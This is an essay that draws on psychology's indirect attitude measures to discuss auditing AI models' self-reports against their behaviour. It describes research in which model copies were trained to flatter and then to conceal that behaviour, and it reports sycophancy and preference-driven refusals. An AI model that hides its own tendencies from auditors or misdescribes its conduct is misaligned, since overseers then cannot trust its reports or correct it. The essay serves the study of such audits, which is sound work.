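# Indirect measures of human attitudes as a precedent for auditing the motives of AI models

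## Why attitudes and motives are measured indirectly

In psychology, indirect measurement means inferring what people like, dislike or want from how they perform a task or behave, without asking them. Psychologists have built such tests for about a century because people's accounts of themselves may leave out what drives their behaviour. Some testers show people inkblots and interpret the answers. Others time how quickly people sort words, as in the Implicit Association Test (IAT), or leave a temptation within reach and record who gives in to it. These tests have a mixed record, which is newly relevant because researchers who examine AI models face a similar problem with models' accounts of themselves.

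### Attitudes, motives and two ways to measure them

An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably. People can have attitudes towards nearly anything. The examples in the handbook chapter *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) include loving one's hometown and opposing a new law.

A motive is a lasting goal or drive that explains a pattern of behaviour. For example, a colleague might volunteer for the hardest project, do difficult crosswords on the train and drop any game once it becomes easy. Psychologists might explain these otherwise dissimilar habits by a single motive, the need for achievement. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, describe this need as a capacity to get pleasure from mastering challenging tasks.

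A self-report is any answer in which someone describes their own attitudes, motives or likely behaviour, such as a diner's rating of four stars out of five on a restaurant's feedback card. An indirect measure infers the attitude or motive from performance or conduct. For example, a cook might judge what diners thought of the soup by checking how much they left in their bowls. This measure can mislead because some diners leave soup they liked when they are full.

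Much of the literature calls these two kinds of measure "explicit" and "implicit", but "implicit" is misleading because it suggests that people are unaware of the attitude being measured. Fazio and Olson (2003), in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*, objected that nothing in the procedures shows such a lack of awareness. A slow response to a pairing of words, for example, does not establish that the person is unaware of the dislike behind it. They proposed applying "implicit" to the measure rather than the attitude, and preferred the terms "direct" and "indirect" measures. In a later review, *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) found that defining "implicit" as "indirectly measured" had more supporters than defining it by a mental process.

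### Why asking may fail

According to Wittenbrink and Schwarz (2007), in *Implicit Measures of Attitudes*, self-report still dominates attitude measurement across the social and behavioural sciences, usually through rating scales or a choice among set answers. It is cheap and works well enough for many purposes. But respondents may sometimes be unwilling or unable to give an unbiased answer, a concern Wittenbrink and Schwarz trace to the early days of attitude research.

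Some people are unwilling to answer truthfully about drug use or sex because the truth would embarrass them. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting on such topics is quite common and largely situational, depending on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report and on how the researchers designed the survey. This finding is fairly hopeful for anyone who wants to keep asking questions, since researchers can change a survey's design.

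It is harder to show that people are unable to report their motives. The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues argued in 1989 that people might not be aware of their true motives, and *The motivational unconscious* (Kihlstrom, 2019) reviews the evidence since then. In one experiment, researchers flashed happy or angry faces at people, masked so that they were not consciously seen, and then let them pour themselves a drink. Those who were already thirsty poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones, but reported no significant change in how they felt. Kihlstrom interprets this as an unconscious change of feeling that altered an unconscious motive to drink. However, the participants failed to report a change in mood, which does not show that they were unaware of their motive to drink. Some related studies, in which reading words about achievement or cooperation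 seemed to trigger the matching goal, did not replicate, although a pooled analysis of 133 similar studies found a modest average effect.

A mismatch between what people say and what an indirect measure shows can therefore have more than one explanation. Fazio and Olson note that the person may lack access to the association, or may know about it and prefer not to admit it. People may also express attitudes that are less favorable than their behavior. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1934 study by Richard LaPiere, in which American hotel and restaurant proprietors expressed attitudes towards serving a young couple from China that were decidedly more negative than the way they treated the couple in person. Concealed prejudice cannot explain this result; answering a question in the abstract somehow differed from dealing with two people at the front desk.

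### How to read a correlation

Nearly all the evidence about these measures comes as correlations. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation, with zero meaning no such relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance, or differences between people, on one measure that goes along with differences on the other.

| *r* | Share of variance (*r*²) | Of 100 people above average on one measure, number above average on the other |
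|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53 |
| .30 | 9% | 60 |
| .50 | 25% | 67 |

The last column assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the number would be 50. Correlations that researchers report as clear successes can still leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

Köllner and Schultheiss pooled 167 correlations, from 6,151 people, between questionnaires about motives and picture-story exercises, in which people write stories about pictures and coders score the stories for signs of a motive. The average correlation was .13, which means that each measure explains less than 2% of the variance in the other. They regard a correlation of about .10 as a sign that two measures are effectively independent. They were more hesitant to say this about .24, the average correlation that an earlier analysis had found between the IAT and self-reported attitudes.

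A figure like .13 may mean that people have little insight into their motives, or that one of the two instruments is poor. We need some terms to decide between these explanations.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result across its items, occasions or scorers. A tester can estimate it from one sitting by checking whether the parts of the test agree with one another (internal consistency), or by testing the same people twice (test-retest reliability). Where judges have to interpret the responses, the tester also needs to know whether two judges would score them the same way. These figures can differ a lot for one instrument. Greenwald and Lai put the average internal consistency of the IAT at .80 and its test-retest reliability at .50, which means that the parts of the test agree well within a session, but people's rankings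 change between sessions.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. The amount of soup left in diners' bowls is a reliable enough measure if two cooks would agree on it, but it may still reflect how hungry the diners were more than how much they liked the soup. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" to mean an attribute that psychologists postulate to explain test performance, such as anxiety-proneness.

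Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the idea with an invented test called X. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The sweating is the criterion, the outcome against which the tester checks the test. The .50 is the test's predictive validity, its correlation with behaviour that someone records separately. If the tester collects the scores and the sweat measurements at about the same time, Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity instead. The correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that X measures anxiety-proneness, a sceptic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over a failed exam. The correlation can't settle which of them is right.

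Other correlations can help show what X measures. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Such agreement between different measures of the same thing is called convergent validity. X has almost no correlation with vocational aims or social class, which Cronbach and Meehl consider fairly safe grounds for dropping the ambition theory. This illustrates discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to agree less than measures of the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959) insisted in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new test needs both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else.

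One common cause of such unwanted agreement is a method effect, in which scores agree because the tests share a format. Campbell and Fiske cite an early complaint about rating scales by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality. The two traits are very unlikely to be so closely related. More plausibly, raters formed one general impression of each teacher and moved every rating up or down to match. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single continuum. Agreement between two very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity only as the methods become more different.

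Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction when added to cheaper or more direct measures. Suppose a tester asks each student "Do exams make you nervous?" and finds that adding scores on X to the answers doesn't improve the forecast. X then has no incremental validity for this purpose, despite its correlation of .50. Indirect measures tend to be slower and more expensive than asking a question, so incremental validity is often what matters to whoever is paying for them.

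### What measurement error does to a correlation

Unreliable scores contain random error, and random error in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Under the standard assumption that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the size of the effect is:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If an attitude test has a reliability of .5, a record of behaviour has a reliability of .6, and the true correlation between the attitude and the behaviour is .35, the observed correlation would be about .19 (.35 × √(.5 × .6)). The attitude would appear to account for less than 4% of the variance in behaviour, when it actually accounts for 12%.

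The formula also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. With a test-retest reliability of .50, a single score cannot be expected to correlate above about .71 with any criterion, even one measured without error. Greenwald and Lai report a test-retest reliability of only .26 for evaluative priming, which times how fast people judge a word as good or bad just after seeing a picture or another word. That lowers the limit to about .51.

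Researchers often estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This correction is legitimate, but the result depends on which reliability estimate they use. An observed correlation of .19 becomes .35 if the test's reliability is taken as .50, but only .27 if the researcher uses an internal consistency of .80 instead. The corrected figure also applies only to perfectly reliable measures, so anyone interpreting a single score from a real test has to use the .19.

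### The same problem in AI models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Both stages shape its reply when a user asks whether it has political leanings, as they shape all its replies. The text contains many examples of people explaining themselves, and the later training favours some ways of answering over others. A model trained to reply that it has no political preferences will tend to give that reply whether or not its news summaries lean to one side. Its self-description can be wrong without any intent to deceive, because nothing forced it to match the model's behaviour.

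*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that what a model says about its behaviour can differ from what it does. The researchers trained copies of an open model to show unwanted behaviours such as flattery. At first the copies often acknowledged the behaviour when asked. The researchers then collected those exchanges, rewrote the answers so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, and trained the copies on the new versions. The copies then acknowledged their behaviour far less often, but every copy still showed it more strongly than the original model did. Because this training was aimed at concealment, we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training has the same effect. A smaller finding, which may be more relevant to ordinary models, is that copies that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it acknowledged it more readily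 than copies that had learned it from examples. This is what we would expect if a model's answers about itself draw on what it has read about itself.

"Motive" means the same for a model as for a person, a standing goal or drive that explains a pattern of behaviour, and it implies nothing about consciousness. This use fits Cronbach and Meehl's account of a construct, in which attributing one to someone means saying that they will, with some stated probability, act in a certain manner in a certain situation. Attributing a motive is justified when it predicts conduct that a description of past behaviour would not. Suppose a model praises weak essays. If the praise is a habit of style, it should continue after the user explains that compliments are annoying, but the model should become blunt if it has a goal of winning approval.

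An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. The auditor may be a person or another AI model. The auditor can converse with the model being audited, supply the opening words of its answers, or inspect its internal activity while it responds.

An auditor who follows the psychologists' order of work first compares what the model says about itself with what it does, because an elaborate test is unnecessary if asking the model is enough. If the two differ, the auditor chooses or builds a task on which models with and without the suspected motive should perform differently, and fixes the scoring rule in advance. The auditor then checks that the scores stay consistent when the wording changes and when the test is repeated. The next step is to look for other explanations, such as a lack of skill at the task, and to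 compare the scores with a differently built measure and with behaviour recorded elsewhere. Nobody can look up an ordinary model's true motives, so it also helps to try the method on models with known, planted motives. The auditor judges the particular model last, using both its score and how common the motive is among models of that kind.

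## Finding out whether people cannot report an attitude or will not

A tester who suspects that people are hiding an attitude can try to make them more candid, for example by promising anonymity. This won't help if they don't know they have the attitude, and the tester then needs a measure that doesn't depend on their knowing. Psychologists have tried to tell concealment from unawareness, mostly by removing one and checking whether the misleading answers remain.

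### Mistaken accounts of one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for inability comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, possibly because shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked about it directly.

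These people had no obvious motive to hide the effect, so embarrassment is an unlikely explanation. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, without observing the actual process. They tested this with 152 students, who read a harrowing scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them in a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it believed that it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect. Since students could give this answer without having had the experience, it probably doesn't come from introspection.

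Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgments. Another weakness is that each shopper in the stockings experiment made only one choice, and a position effect becomes visible only when someone compares many choices. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no influence, so some of the denials may have been correct.

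The experiment is also about causes, which are harder to report than attitudes. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred and were wrong only about why. Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment, by Bem and McConnell, that is more directly about attitudes. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing that they had freely chosen to, shifted towards the position in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, so they could report the attitude but seemed not to know that it had changed.

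### The bogus pipeline

Other psychologists concentrated on unwillingness. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall (1971) assumed that nobody wants to be second-guessed by a machine. In their method, researchers persuade people that a fake device can read their true feelings, then ask them to predict its reading.

Sigall and Page used the method in an experiment on stereotypes with 60 white male students. Each student first filled in a short opinion questionnaire, which an accomplice secretly copied. The experimenter then attached electrodes to the forearms of half the students and told them that the machine detected tiny muscle movements that revealed a person's first, undistorted reaction. The experimenter went through the questionnaire again while the accomplice, in the next room, moved the machine's needle to each answer the student had given. The experimenter also invited the student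 to try to fool the machine on one item. The experimenter then covered the dial and asked the student to predict the machine's reading of how well each of 22 traits described either Americans or Black Americans. The other students rated the traits without the machine.

On a scale from −3 to 3, students giving ordinary ratings put "honest" at .67 for Black Americans and −.27 for Americans. With the machine, the order reversed: "honest" was rated −.33 for Black Americans and .60 for Americans. The rating of "lazy" for Black Americans rose from −.73 without the machine to .60 with it.

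Jones and Sigall considered it possible that the machine had brought out what the students really thought, but they offered two other explanations. One is that students who were unsure of their feelings overstated their prejudice, because it is less embarrassing to admit to bigotry and have the machine show tolerance than the reverse. This doesn't easily explain why ratings of Americans improved. The other is that the machine directed attention to gut feelings. A student who had heard that everyone harbours some buried hostility might predict a hostile reading and still sincerely reject the stereotype. Plant, Devine and Brazy later reached a similar view in *The bogus pipeline* (2003), concluding that answers given to the machine reflect people's awareness of their own biased reactions, while private answers reflect whether they think the stereotype is appropriate.

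In 1993, Roese and Jamieson pooled 31 bogus pipeline studies and found a reliable shift away from socially desirable answers. The shift was larger when researchers asked people to guess the machine's output. Guessing might make people more candid, or it might encourage them to imagine what such a machine would show. *How Dissociated Are Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes?* (Nier, 2005) cites some evidence for greater candour from an experiment in which people who guessed the output gave answers that better matched what had happened to them. Unwillingness therefore seems to explain part of the misreporting on sensitive topics, but these studies can't show how much misreporting would remain if everybody were candid.

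### One attitude or two

Psychologists have proposed two main theories of why reports and indirect scores diverge. The first grew out of memory research. Gawronski (2019) traces the IAT to findings that past experience can influence people's responses even when they don't remember it. For example, people who have briefly seen a list of words may be better at completing fragments of those words, even if they can't recognize the words at better than chance. In 1995, Greenwald and Banaji extended this idea to attitudes. Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, then argued with Lindsey and Schooler in 2000 that a person can hold two attitudes towards the same thing, produced by different mental processes. Someone who grew up afraid of dogs and later came to like them might keep the old reaction alongside the new opinion. A questionnaire and an indirect measure could then give different results and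 both be accurate.

Fazio's MODE model ("motivation and opportunity as determinants") needs only one attitude to explain why a questionnaire and a fast sorting task can give different results. The attitude can come to mind automatically when a person meets its object, and it will shape the person's response unless they have both a reason to deliberate and the time and mental resources to do so. A questionnaire gives people who want to appear fair plenty of time to adjust their answers, while a fast sorting task gives them very little. Fazio and Olson also doubt that a questionnaire answer reveals a second stored attitude, since a person may form the answer only when asked.

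If the MODE model is right, the gap between indirect scores and self-reports should be widest where people care how they look, and should shrink when they have less reason to adjust their answers. Some evidence supports this. Fazio and Olson report that the two measures matched quite well in early studies of mundane, uncontroversial objects, but that the correlations for prejudice tend to be low. If people instead hold two separate attitudes, a gap can remain even when they are completely candid.

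Indirect scores tend to predict spontaneous behaviour, while self-reports tend to predict deliberate behaviour, and some researchers cite this as further evidence for separate attitudes. But the MODE model also implies this pattern, because people have less opportunity to adjust spontaneous behaviour. Neither theory settles whether people are aware of what an indirect measure picks up, and the person with the old fear of dogs, for example, may be fully aware of it.

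### Changing the pressure and the format

Nier tested the role of social pressure by using the IAT as the bogus pipeline. He gave 112 white undergraduates a race IAT and a questionnaire about racial attitudes. He told one group that the IAT was the closest thing psychologists had to a lie detector, a second that it was a poor measure of racial attitudes, and a third nothing about its accuracy. The questionnaire correlated .51 with the IAT in the first group, but only .18 in the second and .14 in the third. Half the students answered the questionnaire before they took the IAT. In the first group, the correlation was about the same for these students, so it wasn't higher simply because students adjusted their answers to fit how the test had gone.

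The MODE model predicts this result, but the evidence is modest. Each group had about 40 students, and the differences between the correlations only just passed a one-tailed significance test. The first two groups were also told to give the answers they thought the computer would predict, and this instruction probably changed some answers by itself. Even the students who had heard that the IAT was a poor measure expressed more prejudice than they had weeks earlier. Their average rose from 2.13 to 2.96 on a seven-point scale.

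A questionnaire and an indirect measure also differ in ways unrelated to candour. Nier's questionnaire asked for opinions on topics such as discrimination and equal rights, while the IAT had people sort faces and words. Payne, Burkley and Stokes, in *Why do implicit and explicit attitude tests diverge?* (2008), tested how much this matters with the affect misattribution procedure. In this task, people who can't read Chinese see a photo flash up just before a Chinese character, then judge whether the character is pleasant. The instructions tell them to ignore the photo, but they tend to like a character more after a pleasant one. A direct test in a similar format could show the same photos and ask people to rate them instead. Over four studies, the correlation between direct and indirect tests rose as the formats became more alike, until it was higher than in most previous research.

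The two kinds of measure may therefore seem independent largely because the tests being compared are so different. However, matching the formats can also make scores correlate for reasons other than attitude, since someone who tends to press "pleasant" after certain kinds of picture may do so in both tests. The higher correlations show that different formats can hide agreement, but they probably overstate how well the attitudes themselves agree.

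### Predicting one's own score

A more direct test of awareness is to ask people to predict their results on an indirect measure. In 2014, Hahn and colleagues had people predict their results on five IATs, each about a different pair of social groups, before taking them. The researchers compared each person's five predictions with that person's five scores. In *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of 17 exact replications, the average correlation was .56 after a correction. It was .61 in laboratory studies and .37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all the replications, so they are not independent of his laboratory.

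Unlike the correlations in the previous section, the ones in this research are calculated within each person. A high correlation therefore means that people know which groups they react to more or less favourably, but not that they know how biased they are compared with others. Goedderz (2023) points out that the same participants systematically underestimated and mislabelled their results.

People might also predict the pattern from general knowledge, much as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* guessed the effect of a description they hadn't read. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested this with five IATs about gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge predicted part of the pattern, but people's own predictions were significantly more accurate than those of randomly chosen others, so people do seem to know something about their own reactions. In *Awareness and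 Calibration*, people did about as well on a topic that isn't socially sensitive, predicting their reactions to baked goods with an average correlation of .55.

Even so, they might be inferring their scores from their conscious opinions. A person who knows that they prefer cake to bread can guess the result of a test comparing the two. To rule this out, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, created new attitudes in the laboratory, with procedures that pushed the self-reported attitude one way and the indirectly measured attitude the other. People's predictions were then either unrelated to their scores or accurate only for those whose two attitudes happened to agree. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* covers eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 people. The link between predictions and scores was .38 for people whose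 two attitudes agreed and .11 for people whose attitudes diverged. (These are standardised regression coefficients, which can be read much like correlations.)

I think this is the strongest reply to Hahn, though a reaction created during an experiment may be harder to notice than one a person has had for years.

Someone who has often felt uneasy around dogs can use those memories to predict a test result. The philosopher Jules Holroyd, whose view *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses, argues that people know such attitudes only by observing their own behaviour in this way. The source of the knowledge matters most to a tester when opinions and indirect scores diverge, because predictions based on conscious opinions will tend to fail then. An indirect measure would also be most useful in those cases.

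Researchers also dispute whether people notice the influence that the affect misattribution procedure measures, though the procedure had seemed especially likely to work without their knowledge. Bar-Anan and Nosek (2012), in *Reporting Intentional Rating of the Primes Predicts Priming Effects*, analysed results from 354 volunteers who took a racial version. They asked the volunteers afterwards whether the photos had influenced their ratings of the characters, and whether they had deliberately rated the photos instead. Reports of influence correlated .34 with the size of the effect, and reports of deliberate rating correlated .46. Most of the evidence that the task measured attitudes came from about a third of the sample, who had noticed an influence or sometimes rated the photos on purpose. Among people who reported no deliberate rating, scores on one half of the task didn't significantly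 predict scores on the other.

These reports came after the task, so people may have inferred from their answers that they had been influenced. Seven later experiments with 2,350 people support this possibility. Participants reported more influence when a photo and a rating matched, even when they were judging someone else's responses or when the photo appeared only after the rating. If strong effects lead people to report an influence, sorting people by their reports also sorts them by the strength of the effect. The group reporting no influence would then have weak and unreliable scores whether or not its members had been aware of any influence.

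### What a gap can show

A gap between a self-report and an indirect score is therefore equally weak evidence of an unconscious attitude and of lying, because unreliable scores, mismatched formats or inattention can also produce one. Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* reports six studies in which people who had predicted their IAT responses became readier to acknowledge bias. In the studies that compared the two, their stated preferences also moved closer to their indirect scores. At least some of these people had apparently been able and willing to report their reactions, but had not paid attention to them until someone asked.

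A tester can narrow down why self-reports and indirect measures differ by repeating the measures, matching their formats, reducing the pressure to look good and asking people to predict their scores. If the difference disappears when only the pressure changes, people were probably unwilling to report the attitude. If it remains after all of these steps, it becomes more plausible that they cannot report it, but the indirect measure may also be picking up something other than the attitude.

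With an AI model, the two possibilities are lack of access and trained denial. A model lacks access if its answers about itself don't draw on whatever produces its behaviour. For example, a model that tends to recommend the first product on any list might explain its choice by praising the product's quality, as the shoppers did with the stockings, because people usually explain such choices that way. Trained denial happens when developers reward a model for denying a behaviour it could otherwise have described, as with the AuditBench copies that researchers trained not to confess.

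An auditor can try to tell whether a model cannot report an attitude or will not by asking it to predict its choices on new lists, or by supplying the opening words of a candid answer. If an accurate and specific description appears only under such prompting, that points to trained denial. A failure to get one is harder to interpret, because training a model to deny a behaviour might also weaken its ability to describe that behaviour, whereas a person who refuses to admit something usually still knows it. A bogus pipeline would also be risky, because a model told that an auditor can inspect its internal activity may produce a confession simply because one usually follows such a claim in stories, even if it has nothing to confess.

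## Comparing what AI models say about themselves with what they do

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers questioned AI models and then recorded what the same models did, to check whether an auditor could rely on the models' self-reports. Some found almost no relation between answers and behaviour, and others found a nearly perfect one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked, which behaviour they compared the answers with, and whether the model could still see its answers when it acted.

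### Borrowed personality tests

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave AI models two questionnaires that psychologists give people. One was about self-regulation and the other about the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared six models before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. This training made the answers much steadier, reducing the variability of the Big Five scores by 40%.

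The researchers then gave 12 trained models tasks adapted from psychology. One measured risk-taking with a card game in which the model chose how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. Another measured sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could keep or change its answer. Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, when chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

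This is weaker evidence against self-report than it seems. In a follow-up from the same group, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific behaviour. The scoring also counts a link between a trait and a behaviour as a failure if it runs in the opposite direction from the human one, but an auditor could still use a model's extraversion score if it reliably predicted caution in the card game.

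*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison by measuring the same traits and values in questionnaires and in everyday replies. The study used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, which established the traits and values each reply expressed. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, then ranked the traits and values that the likelier replies expressed.

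Two questionnaires about the same values ranked them similarly, with an average correlation of .74 between rankings; for two Big Five questionnaires, it was .77. The questionnaires agreed much less with the replies, at about .3 for values and between .11 and .26 for the Big Five. With only five traits to rank, swapping two adjacent traits changes the correlation by .1, so the Big Five figures for single models mean little. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods aren't inherently unrelated.

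Song and colleagues think that models recognize what a questionnaire is measuring and give the socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the subject less obvious, the models' answers to items about the same trait became less consistent. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between 50 models in their answers to 45 human questionnaires. This finding may have a similar explanation. It would be surprising if the questionnaires measured 45 different things, but less so if models differ mainly in how they answer questionnaires.

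### Questions written for models

Perhaps models can describe themselves, but not in terms of the Big Five traits. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits that differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five scales with an internal consistency of at least .93.

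Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three of the tested models judged the replies, though none judged replies from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

| Scale | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of AI judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
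| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

Noise in the human ratings can't easily explain the low figures in the middle column. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, and they were most reliable for guardedness, the trait on which self-reports agreed with them least. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Self-reports of verbosity agreed better with the ratings, but with only 25 models, even a correlation of .40 is uncertain. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

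On the responsiveness scale, self-reports correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings, so an auditor who checked the questionnaire only against those judges would have mistakenly thought it worked.

Other questions might do better. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four responses, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct items (average correlation −.07). The replies came from only 20 requests, so some habits may have had little chance to appear.

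Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour item by item. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, they turned questionnaire statements into realistic requests for advice. For instance, a statement about putting yourself in other people's shoes became a request from a user whose sister has just lost her job and owes the user $500. Across 25 models and 2,357 scenarios, they found considerable gaps between self-reports and advice. Models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but recommended the impulsive option. However, the researchers had encouraged the models to commit to one course of action, which may have made models that would normally hedge look more impulsive.

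### Asking about the exact behaviour

In their follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about the specific behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. The researchers questioned each model under about 54 conditions, varying its standing instructions, its randomness settings and which of two opposite policies the questions were about, such as cautious or bold play. As in Hahn's research on predicting IAT scores, the correlations are calculated within each subject, so they can't show which of two models is more cautious.

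The researchers ran each task twice, once in the conversation that contained the questionnaire and once in a fresh one.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
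| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behavior on the first three tasks, about the same as in people. The Big Five questions were nearly useless, with a best correlation of about .07 on those tasks. But a model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to adopt it, so some of the agreement for the specific questions comes from the questionnaire itself. The results from separate conversations matter more to an auditor, because ordinary users won't have given the model a questionnaire first. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

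On the sycophancy task, the models described themselves fairly consistently in the two settings (.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Their self-reports couldn't predict their behaviour because they didn't seem to have a stable tendency on this task.

Kocielnik and colleagues measured implicit bias with a text version of the IAT and found that models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. They count this as a success for their theory, since people who try hard to suppress bias sometimes show the same reversal. This seems generous, because the correlation between self-reports and implicit measures in people is usually small and positive. The result is still useful to an auditor because the reversal persisted across conversations, so taking these models at their word would be worse than not asking.

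### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

The best evidence that stated preferences can predict conduct comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose one from every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, in almost the same order (correlations of .91 to .92).

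In new conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at .94 to .98. This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because asking a model which recipient it prefers is similar to asking which one to give to, and the user had acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The refusals are more informative. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less (correlations of .57 to .83), though nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing.

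The researchers then told the models that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. On a reading test, two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relation. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On tasks that required several steps and tools, including hacking challenges, preferences made no detectable difference to any model's performance.

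That last result doesn't show that preferences have no effect on such work. Slama and colleagues used only ten recipients per model and a few dozen tasks, too few to detect an effect as small as the one on the reading test. They suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm their preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations too shallow to motivate anything. The difference matters for safety because preferences held back by helpfulness training might still affect behaviour where that training is weak.

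*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap. A single ranking of outcomes predicted about 94% of seven models' further choices between outcomes, yet the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from models' answers with their choices in games. The two differed most consistently on money the model itself would receive. Consistent answers alone therefore do not establish a motive.

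### Letting a model decline to choose

Many studies of stated preferences force the model to pick one of two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters. They asked 24 models to choose the more important of two values, drawn from a set of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

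When the models had to choose every time, the agreement between the two rankings varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and ranked the values using only the remaining answers. Agreement rose across models, in one case from about .2 to about .7. But when the researchers also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models.

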